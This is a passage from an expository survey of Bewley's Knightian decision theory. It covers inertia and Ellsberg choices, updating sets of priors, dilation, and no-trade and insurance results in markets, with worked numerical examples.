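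Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, considers a person who has several complete preferences, all consistent with the objective one, and must combine them. If she is pessimistic about which to use, she values an act at the lowest weighted average of their valuations, over some set of weights. Girlanda gives conditions under which this is maxmin over the full set of priors. At least one of the person's preferences must satisfy caution, and she must be willing to give it all the weight.

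### Ellsberg's choices

Inertia does not settle every choice, as the best-known experiment on unknown probabilities shows. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between a ticket that wins if a ball drawn at random is red and one that wins if it is black. They then choose between a ticket on "black or yellow" and one on "red or yellow". Many prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. A Bayesian cannot strictly prefer both, because if she thinks red is more likely than black, she must also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow".

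Suppose the winning tickets pay 1 in utility and a person believes that between 15 and 45 balls are black.

| Ticket | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Maxmin predicts Ellsberg's choices, because the ticket with known odds has the higher minimum expected value in each pair. Under the unanimity rule, the tickets in each pair are incomparable, and Bewley remarks that his theory therefore leaves the choices undetermined. If the person already holds tickets on black and on "red or yellow", inertia predicts that she keeps both, the opposite of Ellsberg's pattern.

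If a person uses a single prior ρ to choose among the acts that pass, we can predict her choice, but the prediction depends on the default. If the default is no ticket, all four tickets pass and she uses ρ, so she cannot strictly prefer both of Ellsberg's tickets. Suppose instead that the default is a sure 0.3 in the first choice and a sure 0.6 in the second. Then red passes and black fails in the first choice, and "black or yellow" passes and "red or yellow" fails in the second, so she makes Ellsberg's choices. An experimenter testing these models with an urn therefore has to control what subjects get if they choose neither ticket.

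### When the default itself is uncertain

Bewley's decision maker compares an act with the default under one prior at a time. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, consider someone who cannot do this. She knows roughly how well each act might turn out, but not how its results depend on the state, much as a physician may know a drug's effects without understanding the biology behind them. She compares the worst case for the alternative with the best case for the default:

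f is preferred to g if and only if the lowest E_π[f] over a set C exceeds the highest E_π[g] over a set D.

The sets C and D must share at least one prior. If they are equal, the rule is interval dominance, the stricter alternative to unanimity mentioned earlier.

When the default is a sure outcome and C is Bewley's set, she leaves it for exactly the same acts as Bewley's decision maker. An uncertain default is harder to leave. Suppose C and D both run from 0.4 to 0.6. The act (10, 0) then has an expected value between 4 and 6, so she exchanges it only for an act whose lowest expected value is above 6. She refuses (11, 1), which is worth between 5 and 7, although it pays 1 more in both states. She would exchange (10, 0) for the same act plus a fixed bonus in every state only if the bonus were more than 2. For (20, 0), the bonus would have to be more than 4.

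Hedging makes the default easier to leave. If her default is (10, 0) or (0, 10), she refuses to exchange it for a sure 5.5, because its expected value is 6 under the most favorable probabilities she considers. But if her default is an equal mixture of the two, it pays a sure 5, and she exchanges it for 5.5.

The distinctive axiom requires that if a person can rank neither f nor g against some sure outcome x, she cannot rank f against g. So whenever she prefers one act to another, she can name a sure outcome between them. Bewley's decision maker violates this axiom because she prefers (11, 1) to (10, 0) but can rank neither against a sure 5.5. Echenique and colleagues prove that a preference fits both models only if it is expected utility with one prior.

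Using different sets for C and D separates two reasons for keeping the default. A doctor who demands stronger evidence for a new treatment than for the current one has a larger C. A larger D makes a person more reluctant to give up an uncertain default, because she considers more ways it might turn out well.

Echenique and colleagues apply the model to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, yet experiments find that people often bid something else. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder and her strongest rival will bid either 4 or 12. She puts the probability of the lower bid between 0.4 and 0.6. Bidding 10 wins only against 4 and has an expected value between 2.4 and 3.6. Bidding 13 wins against both and has an expected value between 1.2 and 2.8. Bidding 10 is better by at least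 0.8 under every prior, but the ranges overlap, so a bidder who was planning to bid 13 sticks to her plan. If the rival's higher bid were 20, bidding 21 would have a negative expected value under every prior, and a bidder planning to bid 21 would switch to 10.

The twofold model is harder to refute than Bewley's rule because it leaves more acts incomparable. When the default is a sure payoff, the twofold model can explain every pattern of choice that Bewley's rule can, and some that Bewley's rule excludes. For example, suppose someone gives up a sure 0 for (10, 0) when (11, 1) is also on the menu. Bewley's rule excludes this choice because, by its standard, (11, 1) dominates (10, 0), but the twofold model allows it.

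## Updating on data, and whether inertia fades

So far, the decision maker's set of priors has stayed fixed. Data change the set, and therefore which acts she can compare with her status quo. In some situations, more data narrow the set towards a single prior, and Knightian inertia disappears as people gain experience. In others, the set stops narrowing or even widens, so inertia can persist. It can also persist because a person who never leaves her status quo may never collect any data about the alternatives.

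### Updating each prior separately

In *prior-by-prior updating*, a person who learns that an event E occurred updates every prior in her set by Bayes' rule and then applies the unanimity rule to the updated priors. Every prior must give E a positive probability. Bewley's Theorem 1 already has this form, because it compares acts by their expected utilities conditional on the event.

The method suits the unanimity rule because it keeps her preferences consistent over time. Let fEg be the act that pays the same as f if E occurs and the same as g otherwise. A person is *dynamically consistent* if she prefers f to g after learning E exactly when she preferred fEg to g beforehand. For any prior p,

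E_p[fEg] − E_p[g] = p(E) × (E_p[f | E] − E_p[g | E])

Since p(E) is positive, each prior favours the exchange beforehand if and only if it favours the exchange afterwards. In *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, Faro and Lefort (2019) call the link between dynamic consistency and prior-by-prior updating in Bewley's model a kind of "folk theorem". They also show that a dynamically consistent person ignores payoffs in states she knows did not occur.

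Maxmin generally lacks this consistency. The Ellsberg urn from the previous section holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are black, and the rest are yellow. A maxmin person prefers a ticket on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", because its lowest expected utility is 2/3 rather than 1/2. Suppose she will first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both tickets win. If it is not, red has a probability between 0.4 and 0.67 and black between 0.33 and 0.6, so she now prefers the ticket on "red or yellow". Under the unanimity rule, the tickets are incomparable both at first and after she learns that the ball is not yellow.

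Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, repair maxmin by enlarging the set of priors until it is *rectangular*. They add every prior that combines one member's probabilities for the coming news with other members' updated probabilities. In the urn example, this lets the probability of red range from 0.2 to 0.56, although everyone knows that it is 1/3. The lowest expected utility of "black or yellow" falls to 4/9, so the maxmin person chooses "red or yellow" from the start. Bewley's decision maker doesn't need this repair, and it would leave her able to rank fewer pairs of options.

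### Repeated trials with a fixed success rate

Suppose a person can buy a ticket that costs 0.65 in utility and pays 1 if a trial succeeds. Every trial has the same chance of success, but she has no idea what it is. Peter Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a set of priors for problems like this, such as predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag with unknown contents. Each prior acts like a record of s imaginary trials, a share t of which succeeded. After k successes in n real trials, it gives the next trial a success probability of

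(k + s·t) / (n + s)

The set contains a prior for every t between 0 and 1, and all the priors have the same s. With s = 2, the probability of success therefore lies between k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2).

Before any trials this range is 0 to 1, and she refuses to pay anything for a ticket. After 7 successes in 10 trials it is 0.583 to 0.75, so she still refuses at a price of 0.65. After 70 successes in 100 trials it is 0.686 to 0.706, so she buys at that price. If the share of successes stays at 70%, she starts buying after about 26 trials. At a price of 0.69, she would need about 138 trials.

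A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior gives success a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, after 7 successes in 10, so she buys at once. But if she distinguishes two kinds of failure and spreads her prior evenly over the three outcomes, the probability is 8/13, or 0.615, and she refuses. Walley required that inferences not depend on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. His range meets this requirement because it depends only on k, n and s.

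The choice of s is partly a matter of judgement. Walley suggested 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), but *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that with s = 2 the range narrows too fast for kinds of failure that have not yet occurred. For example, 100 trials without a failure bring the highest probability of failure down to 0.02.

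If the set contained priors with every value of s, she would never learn anything. However many successes she saw, some prior would have so many imaginary failures behind it that it still gave success a probability near zero. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a related case with an urn of 100 balls, in which every distribution in the set treats the draws as independent, so past draws don't change the probabilities for the next one. The paper counts this as a defect of the standard model. Walley saw inertia as the natural result of starting with no information.

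Even with s fixed, learning can fail if she observes results only through an unreliable instrument. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) studies a related problem. Priors with t close to 0 put almost all their weight on success being nearly impossible. One success contradicts this if she sees it directly. But if the instrument sometimes reports a failure as a success, she would attribute every reported success to error under those priors. If it also sometimes reports a success as a failure, the range stays at 0 to 1 however much data she collects and however rare the errors are.

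### Significance tests as decisions to leave a default

Econometricians rarely write down a set of priors, but Bewley argued that some of their standard methods are Knightian in spirit. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (2011), he studies linear regression with normally distributed errors. He defines a standardised degree of uncertainty aversion and, for each degree, a set of priors centred on a uniform prior. Updating each prior gives a posterior mean for the coefficients, and the set of these means has the same properties as an ordinary confidence region.

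A simple illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose a person estimates one number from normally distributed data, and her set contains every prior whose density at any value is at most K times its density at any other. The highest posterior mean comes from a prior whose density jumps up by a factor of K at a certain point. It lies c standard errors above the estimate, where

c × [1 + (K − 1)(1 − Φ(c))] = (K − 1) × φ(c)

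and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The lowest posterior mean is equally far below. With K = 2, c is about 0.28. To reproduce the usual 95% confidence interval, with c = 1.96, K has to be about 208. In *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* (1988), an earlier paper, Bewley had asked what level of uncertainty aversion corresponds to the popular 5% significance level. On this illustrative scale, it is very high.

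Suppose a government is considering a job-training programme whose net benefit is proportional to an unknown coefficient, and its default is not to run it. Under the unanimity rule, the government starts the programme only if every posterior mean is positive. If the estimate is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.3, the means range from −0.09 to 1.09, and the government keeps the default. Four times as much data with the same estimate would halve the standard error and narrow the range to 0.21 to 0.79, so the government would start the programme. The rule here is a two-sided test at the 5% level, with "no effect" as the null hypothesis.

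Bewley therefore interpreted a test as determining whether it is rational to act as if the null hypothesis were true. An insignificant result then means that leaving the default is not clearly better. It does not show whether the effect is zero. This interpretation works only if the null hypothesis matches what people would do anyway. If the government were already running the programme, the same insignificant estimate would be a reason to continue it.

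Confidence intervals shrink much more slowly than Walley's range. With a 70% success rate and a ticket price of 0.65, a person who waits until a 95% confidence interval lies above the price needs about 350 trials, compared with 26 using Walley's range. Walley's priors are smooth, so they soon give similar estimates once the data have narrowed the plausible success rates to a small region. The priors in the regression illustration can change abruptly within even a very small region. So how fast inertia fades depends on which priors a person admits as well as on the data.

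### Processes that keep changing

The examples so far assume that every observation comes from the same source. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, consider observations that may come from different sources. They imagine an urn with five balls, each black or white. A coin toss determines the colour of one ball, and the other four include at least one of each colour. In one version, a person draws repeatedly from the same urn, replacing the ball each time. In another, the ball whose colour was set by the coin toss stays the same, but before every draw a new administrator chooses the other four without knowing what happened earlier.

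Suppose 60% of a very long series of draws are black. If there is a single urn and each of her priors gives some weight to every possible composition, she becomes almost certain that three of the five balls are black, and she will pay up to nearly 0.6 for a ticket on black. If the urns change, she can become almost certain that the coin ball is black, but the next urn may contain between one and three other black balls. Her probabilities of black therefore still range from 2/5 to 4/5, and she never pays 0.5 for the ticket. Epstein and Schneider use maxmin, but the unanimity rule leads to the same purchases when the default is a sure payoff.

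Cheng (2026), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, analyses a similar case. Trial i succeeds with probability (1 − δ)θ + δψ_i, where θ is the same for every trial and ψ_i can vary between trials, taking any value from 0 to 1. If the share of successes settles at f, the range of success probabilities for the next trial approaches f − δ to f + δ and narrows no further. For finite samples, Cheng widens the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, by δ on each side. The table compares these ranges when 70% of trials succeed.

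| Trials | Walley's model, s = 2 | 95% Wilson interval | Wilson interval widened by δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.397 to 0.892 | 0.297 to 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.686 to 0.706 | 0.604 to 0.781 | 0.504 to 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0.571 to 0.828 |
| In the limit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

A person who allows for changes of this size never buys at a price of 0.65, because even in the limit her lowest probability is only 0.6.

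Inertia can also last when the process is stable but some of the priors exclude the truth. Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian Learning with Multiple Priors and Non-Vanishing Ambiguity*, connect lasting ambiguity with misspecified priors and Berk's theorem. By that theorem, a prior that rules out the true process eventually concentrates on the process closest to the truth among those it allows. Suppose the true success rate is 0.7, one expert is sure that it is at most 0.6, and another is sure that it is at least 0.75. With enough data, the first expert settles on 0.6 and the second on 0.75. A person who refuses to drop either expert is left with a range of 0.6 to 0.75 permanently.

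### Discarding priors that fit the data badly

One remedy is to drop experts whose forecasts turn out badly. Epstein and Schneider do this with a likelihood-ratio test. They keep a theory of how the data arose only if the probability of the data under that theory is at least α times the highest probability under any theory. Without the test, someone who saw 60% black draws from the changing urns would end up with some posteriors that give probability 1 to the coin ball being black and others that give probability 1 to it being white, because an unusual run of white or black balls among the other four could explain the draws in either case.

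However, discarding priors can break dynamic consistency. Suppose a person consults two experts about an event E. Expert A gives it probability 0.9 and expert B gives it 0.1. If E occurs, a trader will offer her a bet worth 1 according to A and −20 according to B. If E does not occur, he will offer her one worth 1 according to B and −20 according to A. If she listens only to the expert who gave the higher probability to what happened, she accepts whichever bet she is offered. But beforehand, both experts value accepting at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. With prior-by-prior updating, she refuses both bets. Epstein and Schneider avoid the inconsistency by building the original set of priors from the forecasts she will use at each later step, which makes the set rectangular.

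Cheng also points out that the test may reject the true theory. In Cheng's example, Netflix must decide whether to recommend a film mildly or aggressively. A mild recommendation yields 1/2 if a user likes the film and 0 otherwise, while an aggressive one yields 2 if the user likes it and −1 otherwise. Either every user has a 1/3 chance of liking the film, or each user's chance is 3/5 or 1 and Netflix doesn't know which users have which. Suppose that 1/3 is correct, so that the mild recommendation is better by 1/6 and about a third of users like the film. The data are then more likely under a theory that assigns a chance of 1 to exactly the users who liked the film and 3/5 to the others. For every three users, the data have a probability of 0.16 under that theory, compared with 0.148 under the true one. With enough users, a likelihood test rejects the true theory, and Netflix switches to the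 worse recommendation.

Cheng instead keeps every process whose average success probability over the sample is close to the observed share of successes. By the law of large numbers, the true process passes this check in a large enough sample. In the example, Netflix stays with the mild recommendation if the true chance is 1/3 and correctly switches to the aggressive one if the chances are 3/5 or 1.

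Under Bewley's rule, a person leaves the default only if the change raises her expected utility under every process left in the set. As long as the true process is in the set, leaving therefore raises her true expected utility. Maxmin gives a weaker guarantee. Cheng proves that narrowing the set while keeping the truth never makes a maxmin decision worse when every option is a constant plus a positive or zero multiple of the same bet, but can make it worse when some options pay more where others pay less. Suppose Netflix can include the film, which pays 1 if a user likes it and −1 otherwise, or remove it, which pays 0 if the user likes it and 1 otherwise. Once the data rule out a 1/3 chance that a user likes the film, maxmin includes it, because including it has a lowest expected payoff of 1/5, compared with 0 for removing it. If every user's chance is in fact 3/5, removing it would have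 had an expected payoff of 2/5. If removal is the default, Bewley's rule keeps the film removed.

Sometimes ambiguity lasts only because of the updating method. Cheng discusses a model by Reshidi and colleagues in which every signal has the same unknown mean but may have a different, unknown variance. Prior-by-prior updating leaves a range of estimates, because the high signals can be precise and the low ones noisy under one prior, and the reverse under another. The plain average of the signals still converges to the true mean. A person with such data can therefore reduce her inertia by changing how she revises her set of priors, though she gives up the consistency of prior-by-prior updating.

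### Evidence that widens the set

New evidence can also make a person less certain, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) call this *dilation* in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. It occurs when the range of probabilities of an event after an observation strictly contains the range before it, for every possible result of the observation.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives an extreme case, in which a person knows the probability of one event but not how it relates to another. Suppose a treatment works for exactly half of patients. It gives a utility of 1.4 if it works and −1 if it does not, compared with 0 for no treatment. Its expected utility is 0.2 under every prior, so a patient prefers it to no treatment. She then takes a free test for a gene that may or may not affect her response. Given either result, the treatment's chance of working could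 be anything from 0 to 1, so it becomes incomparable with no treatment.

Her next choice depends on her status quo. If it is no treatment, she now refuses, although before the test she preferred the treatment under every prior. If she had already planned to have the treatment, she keeps to the plan, because refusing is not better under every prior either. A patient who foresees the problem can therefore plan to have the treatment before looking at the result, or not take the test. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision.

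*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) treats dilation as less of a problem when people use the ranges as betting prices, because a wider range only keeps someone out of a bet and does not make her incoherent. That is correct, but the patient who refuses after either result still gives up 0.2 in expected utility under every prior she held before the test.

Dilation can occur even when a test's accuracy is partly known. Suppose the probability that a patient has a disease is 0.5, and a test gives the correct result with the same probability a whether or not she has it. If doctors know only that a is between 0.4 and 0.9, a positive result puts the probability of disease between 0.4 and 0.9, and a negative result puts it between 0.1 and 0.6, so either result replaces 0.5 with a range that contains it. If they knew that a was at least 0.6, a positive result could only raise the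 probability and a negative one could only lower it. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) notes that medical guidance recommends that clinicians update under every possible accuracy, and that whether dilation can occur depends critically on the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores rules that narrow the range instead.

More data do not always eliminate dilation, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that it also occurs in the limit in certain models. But dilation can occur only if the observation is related to the event differently under different priors. If the patient knew that the gene had no effect on the treatment, the treatment's expected utility would remain 0.2 after the test.

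### When a person has to try something to learn about it

In all these cases, data arrive whatever the person does, but often she can learn about an alternative only by trying it. Suppose the ticket buyer has seen 7 successes in 10 trials and from now on sees results only for tickets she buys. At a price of 0.65 she refuses the next ticket, so her range stays at 0.583 to 0.75 and she refuses every later one too. She would buy after 70 successes in 100 trials, but she never reaches 100. This follows from Bewley's inertia assumption if she judges each purchase by itself.

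She may do better by comparing whole plans. As an illustration, suppose a farmer can replace her usual seed with a new variety that is either better or worse by 1 every season, and one season's trial shows which. Her probability p that it is better ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. If N seasons remain after the trial, trying the variety and keeping it only if it is better has an expected utility of

(2p − 1) + p·N

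relative to her usual seed. At p = 0.1 this is 0.1N − 0.8, so the trial passes the unanimity test only if at least nine seasons remain. A Bayesian with p = 0.35, the middle of the range, would try the variety even if only one season remained.

A smaller trial reduces the loss and may be just as informative. If a tenth of the farmer's land is enough to show which variety is better, the loss at p = 0.1 falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and she prefers the trial even with one season left. But if her lowest probability is zero, she won't prefer any trial, however small it is and however many seasons remain, because under that prior a trial brings a loss and has no chance of revealing anything useful.

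Walley's model has this problem before the first trial. Priors with t close to 0 make success so unlikely that any plan to buy tickets loses under some of them, so a person who has to pay for her first data never starts. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the problem is less severe because every updated prior gives a chance of about one third or more that the true success rate is above 0.65. If she can buy enough tickets later, a long experiment is then worth its early losses under every prior.

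She still has to carry out the experiment. Early on, buying the next ticket for its own sake is incomparable with stopping. As with Elga's two bets, she has to treat the plan as her status quo, or else find data she doesn't have to pay for. The farmer could look at the harvest of a neighbour who already grows the new variety, and the ticket buyer could watch other people's trials.

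## Predicting when people will trade, insure or sign a contract

A trade takes place only if everyone involved chooses to leave the status quo. When two people consider a single bet with stakes measured in utility, comparing one person's lowest probability with the other's highest is enough to predict whether they will bet. In most markets, people trade goods or money and already hold something whose value depends on the state of the world, so the test must also account for risk aversion.

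### The test for no trade

In an invented example, Ann and Ben are farmers. In a wet year Ann harvests 4 and Ben 2, and in a dry year Ann harvests 2 and Ben 4. Their combined harvest is always 6, so they could insure each other. Each gets utility log x from consuming x. They have the same set of priors, in which the probability p of a wet year takes every value in a range centred on one half. Each farmer's status quo is their own harvest, which economists call an *endowment*.

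Under a given prior, Ann will give up a little wet-year grain if she gets enough dry-year grain in return. Her *relative state price* is the exchange rate at which she just breaks even:

p/(1 − p) × (dry-year holding)/(wet-year holding)

The first factor is the odds of a wet year. The second comes from log utility, under which extra grain matters less to someone who already has more. At the endowments, the price is so half the odds for Ann and twice the odds for Ben. Each prior gives one price, so a set of priors gives a range of prices.

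| Probability of a wet year | Ann's relative prices | Ben's relative prices | Do they trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | yes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.33 to 0.75 | 1.33 to 3 | yes |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.25 to 1 | 1 to 4 | no |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.17 to 1.5 | 0.67 to 6 | no |

The two farmers trade only if their ranges of break-even rates do not overlap. If some price lies in both ranges, then in any exchange at least one farmer receives grain worth no more, at that price, than the grain they give up. That price is this farmer's break-even rate under some prior, so they do not gain under that prior and refuse. If the ranges do not overlap, a small exchange at any rate between the two ranges makes both farmers better off under every prior.

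With a range of 1/3 to 2/3, the two sets of prices meet only at 1. If Ben offers one unit of dry-year grain for each unit of wet-year grain, Ann loses by accepting any amount when p is 2/3. In examples like this one, trade stops once the highest odds in the range reach the ratio of the good harvest to the bad one. With harvests of 5 and 1, the farmers would refuse to trade only if their range was 1/6 to 5/6 or wider. Stronger risk aversion also makes trade more likely. With the original harvests and a utility of −1/x instead of log x, the range would have to be at least 0.2 to 0.8 to prevent trade.

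Bewley used a diagram to show that two people with the same preferences and very unequal endowments might not insure each other. Rigotti and Shannon (2005) prove the general result in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*. Their theorem characterises the *efficient* allocations, those in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If everyone consumes something in every state, an allocation is efficient exactly when all the traders' sets of relative prices have a point in common. With three or more states, three traders may be able to make a three-way exchange that they all prefer even if every pair of their sets overlaps.

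Unlike the classic no-trade theorem in *Information trade and common knowledge*, this test does not involve private information. The theorem shows that traders who start from an efficient allocation have no reason to trade when they receive private information.

### Why maxmin traders insure fully

If Ann and Ben follow maxmin, they insure each other completely, even when p ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Ann is worse off in a dry year, so she evaluates her endowment with p = 1/3, and her relative price is 0.25. Ben is worse off in a wet year, so he uses p = 2/3, and his relative price is 4. Both gain from trading at any rate between 0.25 and 4. Each keeps using the same prior until their two years are equally good, so if they exchange grain one for one, they stop only when both have 3 in each year.

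Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon proved a general version of this result in 2000. If the total endowment is the same in every state, and risk-averse maxmin traders have at least one prior in common, they all end up fully insured. To see why, suppose an allocation leaves someone with uncertain consumption, and each person's consumption is replaced by its average under a shared prior. The averages add up to the total endowment, so the replacement is feasible. Because the traders are risk-averse, a sure average gives more utility than the expected utility of the uncertain consumption under the shared prior. Maxmin traders value uncertain consumption at its lowest expected utility across their priors, which cannot exceed its expected utility under the shared one. The replacement therefore makes everyone who had uncertain consumption better off and no one worse off.

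The argument fails under the unanimity rule because the replacement must be better under every prior, including optimistic ones. If p is 2/3, Ann expects more from her own harvest than from a sure 3. Dana and Riedel (2010), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, point out that if Bewley's traders share a prior, every fully insured allocation is still efficient, but so are many others.

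### Many equilibria, and how inertia selects among them

When Ann and Ben do trade, the theory does not determine how much. An *equilibrium* consists of prices and final holdings such that total holdings equal the total endowment, everyone can afford what they hold, and nobody can afford something they prefer. Suppose p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and wet-year grain trades one for one with dry-year grain. Then any trade in which Ann gives up from 0.4 to 1.6 units of wet-year grain leads to an equilibrium. Below 0.4 both farmers would prefer to trade more, and above 1.6 both would prefer to trade less. There are also equilibria at other prices from 2/3 to 3/2.

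In some of these equilibria, people hold things that they cannot compare with their endowments. Rigotti and Shannon use inertia to select among equilibria, by requiring that anyone who trades finds the result at least as good as their endowment. (Dana and Riedel require strict preference.) Under Ann's least favourable prior, p = 0.6, her new holdings are better than her endowment only if t is below about 0.81, so inertia leaves the equilibria with t between 0.4 and 0.81. It excludes full insurance (t = 1), which gives her a utility of log 3, or 1.099, while her endowment is worth 1.109 under that prior. Inertia also restricts the price to between 3/4 and 4/3.

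Rigotti and Shannon prove that equilibrium prices and allocations are indeterminate in this way whatever the endowments. They also prove that both vary continuously with the data of the economy, so adding a little uncertainty to a standard economy changes its equilibria only a little. If the farmers' range were 0.49 to 0.51, every equilibrium would be close to full insurance. If everyone keeping their endowment is an equilibrium, it is the only one that satisfies inertia. An economist who knows everyone's priors, utilities and endowments can thus predict exactly when there will be no trade, but otherwise only a range for the amount of trade.

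Dana and Riedel (2012), in a later version of their paper, show how to find the equilibria. If each person is assigned one prior from their set and maximises expected utility under it, any equilibrium of that ordinary economy is also an equilibrium for Bewley's traders. Every equilibrium in which Bewley's traders all consume something in every state arises in this way. In the example, t is 0.4 when Ann uses p = 0.6 and Ben uses p = 0.4, and 1.6 when they swap priors. *Pareto Optimality and Indeterminancy of General Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* gives a similar equivalence that also covers incomplete markets, where people cannot trade claims on every state.

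Dana and Riedel use the anchored rule from the previous section to prove that an equilibrium with inertia exists. The rule ranks each act by its lowest expected gain over the status quo. Any equilibrium among people who follow this rule is also an equilibrium with inertia for Bewley's traders. At a price of 1, Ann and Ben exchange 0.4 units under the rule.

Rigotti and Shannon's result that all equilibria are efficient covers only markets in which people trade claims on states once and then consume, as *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* notes. An equilibrium may also not exist if people can sell unlimited amounts of assets they don't own, since people who disagree enough would keep increasing their bets. *Efficient allocations and Equilibria with short-selling and Incomplete Preferences* (2014) shows that in that case an equilibrium with inertia exists exactly when the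 traders' risk-adjusted sets of probabilities overlap in their interiors.

### Trade over time, and when insurance breaks down

When people trade claims that pay out on many dates, they may differ in how they value the future as well as in their priors. Dana and Riedel separate each person's relative prices into risk-adjusted probabilities and an interest rate. An allocation is efficient only if the traders can agree on both. If they agreed only on the probabilities, those with a lower interest rate could gain by lending to those with a higher one.

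Their main example has two people whose incomes always add up to the same total. At date t, one person's income is a constant plus R + U, and the other's is a constant minus R + U. R is the sum of t random shocks, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. U is a similar sum, but the mean of each shock can be anything from −κ to κ. R therefore represents risk and U represents Knightian uncertainty, with a larger κ meaning more uncertainty. Both people get utility −e^(−c) from consuming c.

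In every equilibrium they insure each other fully against R, because they agree about its distribution. With this utility function, removing R is worth t/2 in sure consumption, and removing U is worth another t/2. But under the first person's most optimistic prior, U also adds κt to her expected income. Full insurance against both is then worth t − κt to her, and the same is true for the other person under the opposite prior. Full insurance is therefore an equilibrium with inertia only if κ is at most 1.

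If κ is 1 or more, there is an equilibrium with inertia in which the traders insure against R but do not trade U. Someone who believes that each shock has a mean of 1 wants to keep exactly one unit of U, because the extra risk of keeping more would outweigh the higher expected income. Maxmin traders with the same priors would insure against both R and U in every equilibrium, however large κ is.

The point at which full insurance fails also depends on whether people trade R and U together. If the two people had already insured against R, and this had become their status quo, insuring fully against U would be worth t/2 − κt under the optimistic prior, so they would agree to it only if κ was at most 1/2. Combining a known risk with an uncertain one in a single contract can therefore lead people to insure against uncertainty they would otherwise keep.

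Inertia doesn't select a single equilibrium here either. Dana and Riedel prove that when κ is above 0 but below 1, infinitely many equilibria with inertia lie close to full insurance, and when κ is 1 or more, infinitely many lie close to the equilibrium with no trade in U. The interest rate is also indeterminate. They cite Easley and O'Hara (2010), who study similar conditions for no trade and relate them to the liquidity crisis of the time. That link is a hypothesis about markets and does not follow from the theorems.

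### Missing insurance markets and entrepreneurs

Bewley speculated that uncertainty aversion and inertia might explain why many markets for insurance and forward contracts do not exist. The theorems show that his explanation is possible, but whether it is correct depends on what people believe and what they treat as their status quo.

An invented example shows how such a market could fail. A customer with logarithmic utility of wealth has 100 and may lose 80. An insurer cares only about expected profit. If both know that the probability of the loss is 2%, she will pay up to 3.17 for full cover and the insurer needs at least 1.60. If both instead believe the probability is between 1% and 3%, they don't agree on a premium. Cover is worth 1.60 to her at 1%, her least favorable probability for buying, but costs the insurer 2.40 at 3%, its least favorable for selling. A maxmin customer would use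 the 3% probability to evaluate being uninsured and would pay up to 4.71, so the market would exist.

In *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship* (1989), Bewley adds that starting a new insurance market is difficult because many people must overcome their aversion to uncertainty to join it. He also applies the theory to Knight's idea that entrepreneurs earn profits by making uncertain investments. Since a person with a smaller set of priors accepts more gambles, Bewley concludes that innovation naturally falls to individual investors with unusually low uncertainty aversion.

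Having to cooperate makes people even more reluctant. Suppose a project gains 1.2 in utility if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. One investor thinks the probability of success is between 0.5 and 0.7, so she expects to gain at least 0.1 and accepts. Her partner thinks it is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4 he would expect to lose 0.12, so he refuses, and if both must agree, the project does not go ahead. Dividing the project among more investors would not persuade him. A smaller share reduces his risk, but its expected value is still negative at his lowest probability of success. This differs from ordinary risk aversion, since a Bayesian investor will always accept a sufficiently small share of a project with a positive expected return.

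### Rigid wages and long contracts

Bewley's explanation of wage contracts is also a conjecture. He imagines a firm whose owners and employees have a long relationship and have agreed on how to divide its income fairly. They share all their information, but the firm's prospects are hard to assess. Even if both sides are honest, they may disagree about what the agreed division implies, and no outsider can say who is right. Each side can therefore misrepresent its opinion.

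An arbitrator could not settle the matter, because the owners may invest less if they think the wage is too high, which would also hurt the employees. The two sides therefore have to bargain. Bewley suggests that strikes and lockouts discourage them from exaggerating, since a side that insists on an extreme position may bear the cost of a dispute. Bargaining costs more when the firm's prospects are harder to assess. Simple contracts are easier to evaluate and so reduce these costs, which may explain why wages are rigid and often not linked to prices.

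He explains the length of contracts in a similar way. If the owners convince their employees that the firm can afford only low wages, the employees may keep believing it for years. The owners therefore have as much reason to exaggerate when bargaining over one week's wage as over several years' wages, and bargaining less often is cheaper. The two sides can also reduce bargaining costs by starting from the previous wage and adjusting it for productivity and the cost of living.

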